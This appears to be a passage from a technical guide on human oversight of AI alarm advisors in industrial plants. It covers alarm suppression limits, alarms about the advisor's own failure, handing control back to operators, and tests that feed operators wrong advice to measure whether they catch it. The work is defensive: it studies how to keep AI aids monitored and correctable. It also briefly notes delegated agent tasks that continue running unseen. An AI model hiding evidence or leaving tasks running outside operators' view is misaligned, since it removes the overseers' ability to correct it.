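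The evidence that people use likelihood figures well is weaker than the arithmetic. In Schuler's experiments, people who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who were not. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received an aid's judgement and an estimate of its certainty each time. The aid was fairly accurate, but people gained much less from it than they could have, and less than pairs of people gain from working together. A plant should therefore not rely on operators to interpret "46% likely" during an upset. It is probably safer to let the likelihood determine whether the alarm sounds and where it appears, and to tell the operator which reading to check.

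### Group, suppress and predict

When a coolant pump stops, the plant may produce an alarm for the pump, another for low flow and dozens more for rising temperatures. An advisor can group them into one message, "coolant pump stopped, 30 related alarms", so the operator isn't flooded with separate alarms. But the grouping is only as accurate as the advisor's diagnosis. If a second fault starts at the same time, the advisor may put its alarms in the same group.

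To limit that risk, the software can work out in advance which alarms a stopped pump should cause and in what order. Any alarm that doesn't fit should sound separately from the group. The software should also alert the operator when an expected alarm doesn't appear. For example, if a signal shows that the pump has stopped but no low-flow alarm follows, that signal may be wrong.

Suppression goes further and stops an alarm from reaching the operator. Plants already do this in two main ways. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, and engineers can suppress alarms by design, such as a low-flow alarm on equipment that is switched off. The IEC standard has separate provisions for displaying each kind of suppressed alarm and for monitoring unauthorised suppression.

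An advisor that suppresses alarms from its own reading of the situation is riskier than a fixed rule, because a wrong diagnosis can hide the evidence against it. If the advisor decides that the exchanger is fouling, it may treat a coolant temperature alarm as a consequence and hide it, although that alarm is the best sign that the coolant is warm. The following limits would reduce the danger:

- The advisor may not suppress any alarm on a reading that the operator needs to verify its current diagnosis.
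- The main display always shows how many alarms it has suppressed, and one click opens the list with the reason for each.
- Every suppression expires after a set time unless the operator renews it.
- The next shift sees the list when it takes over.

Engineers also need to review the alarms the advisor suppresses, but a small random sample can easily miss the important ones. Suppose the advisor suppresses 1,000 alarms in a month and ten of them mattered. A random sample of 50 has only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 90% chance, the engineers would need to review about 205. They can do better by reviewing every suppressed alarm from the hour before each upset and a random sample of the rest.

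An advisor can also predict an alarm before any reading crosses its limit. This gives the operator more time, but the displayed readings may still look normal, so the operator may have nothing to check the warning against. The prediction should therefore include something the operator can test, such as "outlet temperature will pass 84°C by 14:10". If the temperature has not moved by then, the operator has a reason to doubt the rest of the prediction.

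Predictions also make the advisor's accuracy harder to judge. If an operator acts on every prediction and prevents the real faults, the log won't show which predictions were correct. An early prediction can go in a list first and become an alarm when the time left before the fault approaches the time needed to respond. Some predictions will prove false before then, without interrupting anyone.

Before the plant switches on any of these functions, engineers can replay old alarms through the software. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarms to see what would have been different. For an advisor, the replay should include every alarm flood on record, and the engineers should check whether the new software would have hidden any alarms that mattered.

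### Tests of AI alarm aids

There is still little evidence on how people work with alarm aids built on language models, and the best of it comes from computer security. Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues as the only one to have followed analysts and language models over time in a working security centre. The analysts used the models to make sense of alerts and gather context, but seldom to make the final decision. Singh and colleagues advise that the models present evidence rather than recommendations.

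This supports using a language model to explain a group of alarms. It only weakly supports using one to decide which alarms control-room operators never hear, because the study describes how analysts work but doesn't measure how many attacks they miss. Analysts can also usually search the logs behind an alert, while a control-room operator may not be able to see the advisor's inputs.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), notes that no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. A plant must therefore measure its own advisor's performance. The false alarm rate is fairly quick to measure. If the advisor raises no false alarms in 3,000 normal periods, the plant can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% per period.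 At ten minutes per period, this takes three weeks.

Measuring how often the advisor misses faults takes a long time. It must catch 59 faults in a row before the plant's staff can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of all faults. At one fault a week, that takes more than a year, and longer if the advisor misses one. Most of the evidence about misses will therefore have to come from recorded or simulated faults, which may be easier to detect than faults nobody has anticipated.

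### Alarms about the advisor itself

An advisor that has failed can look the same as one with nothing to report. The nuclear regulators say reactor operators can trust their present instruments because faults are usually easy to notice, for instance by comparing one instrument's reading with another's. An AI system that works as a black box offers no such check. The regulators suggest that plants may need new features to show the AI's uncertainty, and alarms for questionable performance. Their paper sets out principles, not requirements, but the suggestion suits any plant where the operator can't see the advisor's inputs.

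| Alarm | When it sounds | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor stopped | The advisor has produced no result for a set time | Goes back to checking the readings without it |
| Lost input | A reading that a current recommendation needs has stopped arriving or changing | Gets the reading another way or treats the advice as unverified |
| Low confidence | The plant has moved outside the conditions in which engineers tested the advisor | Follows the normal procedures without the advice |
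| Disagreement | An instrument that the advisor doesn't read contradicts it | Finds out which is wrong before acting |

These alarms need to be separate because each calls for a different response. A general message such as "advisor degraded" would leave the operator to work out the cause from data that may not be on any screen. The low-confidence alarm cannot replace the disagreement alarm, since an advisor that relies on a drifting sensor may give wrong advice with high confidence.

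Alarms about the advisor count towards the same limits as all other alarms. If each of the 600 inputs drops out once a month on average, an alarm for every loss would sound 20 times a day, about a seventh of the plant's allowance. An alarm only for the five readings needed to verify a report of fouling would sound about once every six days. The software can log the other losses for the engineers. It should also combine losses that share a cause, because a failed network cable could otherwise set off 200 alarms during a plant upset.

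The disagreement alarm needs a carefully chosen limit. Suppose the advisor's thermometer and an independent one each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the software compares them every minute. If the errors are independent from minute to minute, a limit of 1.4°C would cause about 69 false alarms a day. A limit of 2.8°C would cause only one every nine days. But if a sensor had drifted by 0.5°C, the alarm with the higher limit would sound only about once a day, and the operator could easily mistake it for a false alarm.

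For slow drift, the software can compare hourly averages instead. Averaging 60 readings removes most of the random error, so a limit of about 0.4°C would cause almost no false alarms and would usually reveal a drift of half a degree within an hour or two. That delay hardly matters for a sensor that drifts over weeks. The plant should also run the minute-by-minute comparison to catch sensors that fail suddenly.

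## Hand control back to the operator

In a handover, the operator takes over control or a decision from the software. This is necessary when the software can no longer do its part of the work. If an advisor stops giving usable recommendations, the operator takes over a decision. If the software also operates valves, the operator takes over the controls too. In both cases the operator needs to know what the plant is doing, but may never have looked at many of the readings the software was using.

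### Three kinds of handover

In a planned handover, the operator knows the time in advance. If the invented chemical plant switches its software off at 14:00 for an update, the operator can spend the half hour before going through the readings.

In a handover initiated by the machine, the software alerts the operator to take over because it can't handle a problem, such as a lost sensor. The operator didn't choose the moment and is probably busy with other work. Sometimes the software disconnects without notice, leaving the operator in control before they know why.

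An operator who starts a takeover has noticed a problem or wants to do the job differently. They are already paying attention but may have misread the situation, especially if the software was responding to data that no screen displays. The screen should therefore show what the software is doing and why, next to the button that turns it off.

### From noticing to a stable plant

A handover has five steps, and the operator can lose time in any of them.

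| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the alarm and turns to the right screen | Other alarms and other work |
| Rebuilding the picture | Reads the vessel temperature, the coolant flow and their trends | Readings the operator has not followed or cannot find |
| Deciding | Works out that the coolant is failing and the feed must come down | Several faults that fit the same readings |
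| Acting | Cuts the feed | Unfamiliar controls and lack of practice |
| Stabilising | Watches the temperature level off and corrects any overshoot | A slow process and lost manual skill |

Inputs the operator has not been watching mainly lengthen the second step. An operator who has followed a reading all shift knows its usual value and recent trend, so they can notice a change at a glance. For a reading that only the software monitored, the operator has to open the right screen, look at the trend and work out what is normal. If no screen displays the reading, someone has to walk to a gauge.

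The software may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. As a heat exchanger fouls, for example, a controller can open the coolant valve wider and keep the outlet temperature normal until the valve is fully open. The valve position is the early sign, but an operator who sees a normal temperature has no reason to check the valve. By the time the controller alerts the operator, the plant has no cooling in reserve.

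### A time budget

Suppose the coolant supply to a reactor vessel starts to fail, and damage follows 8 minutes later. Two minutes into the failure, an alarm signals the operator to take over because the software that manages the feed cannot handle the fault. The operator has been following the 12 values that matter. Reviewing each value takes 10 seconds, twice as long as a simple look, because the operator also checks its trend. Diagnosis takes another 2 minutes, and action takes 1 minute.

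If the software also relied on 12 values that the operator has not been following, the operator has 24 to review. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the operator can open the additional 12 as quickly as the first 12.

| Minutes after the fault | 12 values | 24 values |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Review finished | 4 | 6 |
| Diagnosis finished | 6 | 8 |
| Action finished | 7 | 9 |
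| Damage | 8 | 8 |
| **Margin** | **1 minute** | **1 minute late** |

In general, the margin is

*H* − *A* − *nr* − *D* − *X*,

where *H* is the time from the fault to the damage, *A* the time from the fault to the alarm, *n* the number of values, *r* the time to review each one, *D* the time for diagnosis and *X* the time for action. With these figures, the operator can review at most 18 values. Even the one-minute margin is tight, because it has to cover noticing the alarm and the time the vessel takes to respond to the cut in feed.

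People also vary. Suppose the time needed for a handover has a median of *m* and follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the time available is *B*, the share of handovers that finish late is

1 − Φ(ln(*B*/*m*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the spread. With σ = 0.3 and a median of 5 minutes, about two-thirds of handovers take between 3.7 and 6.7 minutes.

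| | 12 values (median 5 minutes) | 24 values (median 7 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Late if the alarm comes at 2 minutes | 27% | 70% |
| Late if the alarm comes at 1 minute | 13% | 50% |

An average margin of one minute therefore leaves more than a quarter of handovers late. To bring that below 5% with 12 values, the operator would need 8.2 minutes, which is longer than the time between the fault and the damage. No alarm could come early enough, so this plant would need to shorten the operator's task or slow the fault.

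### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time in these studies runs from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average times reported ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

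Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, and when they were watching the road and not holding a device. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and if the request came as a sound or a vibration instead of only on a screen. Age had no consistent effect.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in non-urgent situations. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that they were driving at a simulated 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should plan for the range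 of times as well as the average.

Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies. The table shows their results for the four most common time limits, as Zhang and colleagues report them.

| Time available | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

People evidently take longer when they are given more time, so the first row is not evidence that 1.14 seconds is all a driver needs. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that very short time limits produce fast but poor takeovers, in which drivers tend to overreact. Longer limits give steadier driving and fewer accidents, but beyond a certain point the extra time adds little, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

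### Touching the controls and knowing what is going on

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know that a lorry is overtaking. Researchers time a takeover in several ways, including by when the driver first looks up, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver first brakes or steers. Liang and colleagues count a takeover from the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. They cite two studies in which the time to get physically ready hardly varied between situations.

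The time to the first deliberate input does change with traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. Heavy traffic gives a driver more to take in before acting, much as extra readings do for a plant operator. This supports the idea that unseen inputs lengthen the second step, but only indirectly, because the drivers could see all the traffic by looking.

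None of these times measures how long it takes to regain full awareness. Someone can steer correctly around an obstacle and only then check the mirrors. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that the meta-analysis, which they helped to write, measured how quickly people took over but not how well. They also warn that its averages hide the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash.

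The results also vary widely around the average. In 28 sets of results that Liang and colleagues list, the standard deviation was between about a quarter and three-fifths of the mean. The plant's time budget uses a spread near the bottom of that range, so it may understate how many operators would be late.

Takeover times on real roads can be shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These drivers were probably testing the cars and watching the road closely, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who has stopped paying attention would take over.

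None of these figures should be applied directly to a plant, because a driver usually chooses between braking and steering and can see most of what matters through the windscreen. A plant operator can press a button just as fast as a driver can respond, but may need minutes to work out which button to press.

People who supervise remote vehicles are more like the plant operator, because they know only what their equipment shows them. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues with a simulated car and drone, participants only reported the hazards, so it measured awareness but not takeovers. The supervisor of a remote ship has more time than a driver but can't feel the ship roll or hear the engine. An air traffic controller who takes over from software has to rebuild a picture of many aircraft, including where each will be in several minutes. Both probably need much longer to rebuild the picture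 than to give the first order, so it would be dangerous to base their time budgets on the driving averages.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that the measured airspeeds disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' inputs then destabilised the aircraft.

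The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, describes what followed.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot on the right says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
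| About 30 seconds | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

One copilot took the controls almost at once, but neither copilot regained an accurate understanding of what the aircraft was doing. It climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot at the controls kept raising it.

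The left display showed a wrong speed for only 29 seconds. The flight recorder did not store the speed on the right display, so nobody knows exactly what the copilot at the controls saw in the first minute. All the speeds agreed for a short time after that, but the crew still didn't recover. Restoring a lost input does not restore the operator's understanding, because by then the operator may have found another explanation for the situation or stopped trusting the display.

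The stall warning made this harder. Soon after the captain came back, the aircraft's angle to the airflow was so steep that the speed readings became invalid, and the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A crew listening to the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. An alarm should therefore show when it has stopped working because it lost its input.

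The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the BEA's view that startle and shock explain the copilot's first excessive inputs but not why they continued. The other copilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. He also read out the system messages in what the BEA calls a disorganised way. He had identified the missing data within 11 seconds, but the crew also needed to know which instruments they could still trust and what to do first.

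The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. AVweb also reports that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Both had practised with doubtful airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, according to the BEA's training records, so AVweb's claim that they had no training in that either is too broad. They probably lacked practice with it at cruising altitude, where the autopilot normally flies and where it disconnected on this flight.

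### The rule for cars

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets timing requirements for handing control back to the driver. It covers cars and vans that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The vehicle's request for the driver to take over is called a "transition demand".

| Situation | Requirement |
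|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Make the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks | Make the demand as soon as the system detects the event |
| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Make the demand immediately |
| 4 seconds after the demand, at the latest | Strengthen the warning and add one the driver can feel |
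| No response | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand |
| Severe failure | May start the manoeuvre immediately |

The minimum risk manoeuvre stops the car with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The system has to keep driving until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre starts, which gives the driver some time to regain situation awareness while the car is still under control.

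For a planned event such as an exit, a car travelling at 130 km/h has to issue the demand at least 524 metres ahead if it holds its speed while waiting for the driver. It covers about 361 metres in a 10-second wait, then needs another 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop at 4 m/s². The slowest driver in the experiment by Eriksson and Stanton took 25.7 seconds, by which time the car would already have stopped. That driver had no reason to hurry, though, whereas a car under this regulation gives increasingly strong warnings.

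The car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping for an unresponsive driver, but this minimum is not an estimate of how long a driver needs to regain awareness. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered ten seconds adequate and another that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is ready to take over. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it makes a transition demand. When the demand begins, the car's own screens stop showing films and anything else unrelated to driving.

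During a takeover demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a better test than checking only for hands on the wheel, but it can't detect when a driver looks at something without noticing it.

These times come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a register of the amendments, lists four later supplements, and its summaries mention no change to the times. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes the latest supplement, which revises the wording on the system's status after the engine starts and restricts some lane changes.

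In June 2026 a UN forum also adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Shortly before the vote, drafters amended the new regulation, number 185, changing its requirements for falling back to a person or a safe stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a company's summary of the parallel global technical regulation, systems that rely on a person to take over must first verify that the person is ready. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

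### Warn early and say what has failed

A warning before the software reaches its limit can also give the operator more time. The operator can review six more values for each minute of earlier warning. However, for the operator with 24 values to have a one-minute margin, the alarm would have to come when the fault begins.

A two-stage warning is more realistic. The software first reports that it is losing an input and that the operator may have to take over, then requests the handover if the problem continues. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier driving study in which two-stage warnings improved awareness and reduced stress compared with a single warning. The first warning should be quiet and name something for the operator to look at.

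The request itself should come with a summary short enough to read in half a minute:

- **Failed:** coolant flow sensor, no reading since 14:02.
- **Still working:** vessel temperature, coolant inlet temperature, feed flow.
- **Plant:** vessel at 148°C, rising 2°C a minute, limit 160°C in about 6 minutes.
- **Software:** has stopped changing the feed, which is at 82%.
- **First action:** cut the feed to 50% unless the vessel temperature is falling.

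Suppose the summary takes 30 seconds to read and reduces the review from 24 values to the 12 that matter. The operator then finishes half a minute before the damage occurs instead of a minute after it. These numbers are illustrative, and the gain depends on the summary listing the right 12 values. Like the monitoring software, the program that writes the summary should run separately from the software that is handing over control. The "still working" line should list only sensors that have passed a check against another instrument.

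Delegation between AI agents, which Richard and colleagues warn about, also makes a short summary harder to write. An agent that hands over to an operator may have passed part of the job to another agent that is still working on it. The summary therefore needs to list every task still running and indicate whether each will stop when the operator takes over.

### Transfer control gradually or hold the plant still

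In a planned handover, the operator can take over one task at a time. The software could keep controlling the vessel's level and pressure while the operator takes over the feed, then hand over the rest when the operator asks. Regulation 157 allows a small version of this, in which the car keeps correcting the steering after the driver takes over and gradually reduces its help.

Gradual transfer is a poor choice if the software is acting on bad data, because the software would keep working against the operator during the transfer. It can also leave people unsure who controls what. On Air France 447, one copilot took control and the other took it back, both without announcing it. Later both moved their sidesticks at the same time. In a plant, each valve should have one controller at any moment, the screen should show who or what controls it, and the operator should say aloud what they are taking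 over.

When the time budget shows that the operator cannot finish, the software should put the plant into a safe holding state and then ask for help. For the reactor vessel, this could mean cutting the feed to a level that the remaining coolant can handle. If the hold delays the damage from 8 minutes to 20, an operator given 24 values would finish with 11 minutes to spare.

If the hold takes a minute to have an effect, it must start by 7 minutes, just when an operator with 12 values would finish. If the operator were slightly slower, the software would cut the feed just as they were about to do something else. The screen should therefore count down to the hold from the moment of the alarm, and the operator should be able to start it early.

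Not every process has a safe holding state. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and some chemical reactions become more dangerous when the feed stops. Where a safe holding state exists, it must not depend on the input that has just failed. The designer should choose one that works when the coolant flow is unknown, even if it reduces production more than necessary.

### Practise the work by hand

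A good summary helps little if the operator can no longer run the process. The Berlin students whose aid carried out the actions for them lost a little manual skill in a single session. Researchers disagree about whether automation affects licensed crews in the same way.

Hours on duty do not count as manual practice. The copilot at the controls of Air France 447 had flown 368 hours in the previous six months and made 16 landings, one for every 23 hours. He had probably spent most of that time supervising an autopilot in cruise. A control-room operator who has accepted good advice for two years has similar experience.

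Practice should match the conditions in which a handover is likely. Operators at the invented plant could run one section by hand during quiet periods and rehearse the dangerous cases in a simulator. In some rehearsals, the software should disconnect without notice while the trainee is busy. Drivers took over faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, which suggests that even one rehearsal helps, but this does not show how long the benefit lasts. The plant can find a suitable interval between rehearsals by timing how quickly operators take over one, three and six months after practice.

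### Return control to the machine

Once the plant is stable, the operator will usually want to use the software again. A failed sensor can recover for a few seconds and fail again, as the speed readings did on Air France 447. If the software resumed by itself whenever the sensor recovered, control could pass back and forth while the operator was still trying to understand the fault.

Regulation 157 requires a deliberate action by the driver to switch the system on, and only if the driver is ready, the system has passed its own check and the road is suitable. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again. A plant could adopt similar rules:

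1. The operator or an engineer has found out why the software handed over.
2. The failed input has been steady for a set time and agrees with an independent instrument.
3. The operator enters any manual changes the software cannot detect, such as a valve that someone closed by hand.
4. The software shows what it would do next, without doing it, and the operator agrees.
5. The operator switches it back on and watches its first few actions.

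The fourth step matters most when the software uses inputs the operator cannot see. If the software would immediately raise the feed to 82% again, it may still be relying on its assessment from before the fault. The operator can discover this while the feed is still under manual control.

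## Test the operators and judge the evidence

After a plant has settled its displays, alarms and handover procedures, it still needs to test whether its operators catch the advisor's errors. It has to measure what operators know, and then observe what they do when the advice is wrong. Asking them is not enough, because people who feel well informed may know less than they think.

### Ways to measure awareness

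| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe (SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | Answers about the situation, with the simulation stopped and the displays blank | Whether the operator knows where to find a reading |
| Questions during the task (SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method) | Answers and response times, with the displays still visible | What the operator knew before the question prompted a look |
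| Self-rating (SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | How well informed the operator feels | Whether the operator is right |
| Log of data opened | Which readings the operator called up, and for how long | Whether the operator took them in |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes pointed | Whether the operator understood what was there |
| Physiological signals | Brain activity, heart rate, breathing, sweating | What the operator knows about any particular reading |

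Freeze probes come closest to measuring understanding, because their questions have right answers. For the heat exchanger, a perception question could be whether the coolant flow is normal, and a projection question could be whether the outlet will pass 84°C in the next ten minutes. The most useful comprehension question is which reading would show that the advisor's diagnosis is wrong, because an operator who has only memorised the diagnosis can't answer it.

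Some questions should be about readings that no screen displays, with "not shown in the control room" as one of the answer choices. An operator who chooses a different answer does not know which readings the screens leave out.

With SPAM, a quick correct answer suggests that the operator already knew the answer or knew where to look. But the question can also point the operator to evidence that the advice is wrong. For example, asking for the coolant inlet temperature sends the operator to the one reading that would expose a false report of fouling. If a test includes wrong advice, questions about the relevant readings should come after the operator's decision.

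SART asks people to rate the demands on their attention (*D*), the supply of attention and information (*S*) and their own understanding (*U*). The score is

*U* − (*D* − *S*).

SART is a poor way to compare work with and without an advisor, because its score rises when the work feels easier. The score is understanding plus supply minus demand. Suppose an operator's ratings without an advisor total 14 for understanding, 18 for supply and 15 for demand, for a score of 17. If an advisor that delivers finished diagnoses makes the work feel easier and demand falls to 9, the score rises to 23, even though the operator has learned nothing more about the plant.

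Gaze and data logs avoid this problem but can't show understanding either, so the experimenter also has to ask what the readings showed.

### Predicting awareness without questions

Freeze probes interrupt the work, so a plant can't use them during real operation. Researchers have tried to predict probe scores from signals they can record continuously. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, including an eye tracker and electrodes that recorded brain activity (EEG). The participants did a 24-minute flight simulation, watching dials, managing fuel, answering radio calls and taking over when an autopilot failed.

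The simulation stopped twelve times, at unpredictable moments. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91. On average, they got 4.87 out of six right, or 81%. Guessing alone would average three out of six, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 62% of the answers.

The table shows how much of the variation in scores the models predicted in data they had not been trained on. A 1 means perfect prediction, and a 0 means the model did no better than always guessing the average.

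| Level of awareness | One model for all signals | Separate predictions from six sensors, combined | Eye tracker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The signals do contain some information. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, the predictions were worse in all 50 repetitions. An eye tracker and EEG together reached 0.48 for the total score. But even the six-sensor model missed the total by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. Always guessing the average would miss by about 0.80 if the scores were normally distributed. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be accurate enough for real-time use.

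The results may also be too favourable. Each score was an average over three neighbouring trials, and the models were trained on other scores from the same people, so the held-back scores overlapped with the training scores. A control room would need predictions for operators who were not in the training data, and this experiment did not test that.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how people rate their own situation awareness. They identified 11 factors, such as training, stress and available time, from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants. They then ran a simulated steam generator leak with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. A neural network used the factors to predict the participants' SART ratings, with average errors between 13.8% and 16.5%,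 depending on the version.

The researchers conclude that the model can replace the questionnaire, but even a perfect replacement would predict only how well informed operators feel. An operator who confidently believes a wrong diagnosis could get a high score from both the model and the questionnaire.

A second part of the model estimates awareness over time. The researchers compared its estimates with SART scores and called the two equivalent because they found no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.385). The test doesn't establish equivalence, because it used only 14 values and could easily have missed a real difference. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide in advance how large a difference mattered, and then show that the data ruled out a difference that large.

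The comparison with freeze-probe scores looks better, with differences of about 2%. However, the scores hardly changed during the scenario.

| Phase | Model | Freeze probe | Model's starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.778 |
| Fault recognition | 0.769 | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| Start of recovery | 0.764 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Stabilisation | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

The model would have been closer to the freeze-probe score in every phase if it had kept its starting value throughout. The paper also lists four freeze-probe scores but describes only two pauses. These results don't support using the model to warn that an operator is losing track of the plant.

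### An acceptance test

Measures of awareness help explain why operators miss errors. To find out how often they miss them, the plant has to give them wrong advice in a simulator. An acceptance test before the advisor goes into service could work as follows:

1. The plant tests the operators who will use the advisor, after their normal training, with the real displays and the software release it plans to install.
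2. The test takes place within an ordinary simulator session, with the usual workload. Operators know that any equipment in the simulator may fail, but not that this session tests the advisor.
3. The advisor gives a long run of right recommendations. A few are early warnings that the displayed readings don't yet confirm.
4. Without notice, the advisor gives a wrong recommendation.
5. As soon as the operator accepts or rejects it, the simulation stops. The examiner asks what the readings showed and compares the answers with the log.
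6. A comparison group deals with the same fault without an advisor.

The plant has to count rejected good advice, including the early warnings, as well as accepted bad advice.

The wrong recommendations should have different causes, since each calls for a different response.

| Cause of a false report of fouling | What the operator can see | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor misinterprets sound data | A displayed reading contradicts the advice | Reject the advice |
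| A sensor shared with the operator has drifted | The displayed reading agrees with the advice, but an independent thermometer doesn't | Check the thermometer, then reject the advice |
| A sensor behind an unseen input has drifted | Nothing on any screen contradicts the advice | Get a local reading, or choose an action that is safe either way |

A test that uses only the first cause shows whether operators pay attention, but not what happens when they lack data. If the plant assigns operators to the causes at random, the difference between the first and third rows estimates the harm done by the missing data.

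The comparison group shows whether the advisor caused the mistake or the fault was hard to diagnose. In the first Berlin experiment, only the unaided group's results showed that the aid caused the mistakes. The same operators can serve as the comparison group if they first diagnose a different fault of similar difficulty without the advisor. Half of them should diagnose the first fault unaided and the second with the advisor, and the other half should do the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty does not distort the result.

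Even with a comparison group, a small test can detect only a large effect. Suppose unaided operators get the fault wrong 10% of the time. The plant needs about 32 operators in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 199 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 20%.

Some features of a plant are hard to reproduce in a test, such as how rarely the advisor is wrong. It may err once in several hundred recommendations, and no test session is long enough to include that many. People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so operators will probably do worse in service than in the test.

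### How many trials are enough

If 30 operators each receive one wrong recommendation and all of them catch it, the plant still cannot conclude that its operators always catch errors. Even if operators followed wrong advice 9% of the time, about one such test in 17 would end with every error caught.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

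*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 trials, this is 9.5%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*. The table shows how many trials the plant needs for a given limit, including when it accepts one or two failures.

| To show that the failure rate is below | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

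The plant has to choose the column before the trials start. If it adds trials after each failure until the numbers look good enough, the 95% no longer applies.

A strict test also rejects many good arrangements. If operators really follow only 1% of wrong recommendations, they meet a 2% limit, but they have a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a failure. Allowing up to two failures in 313 trials raises that chance to 39%.

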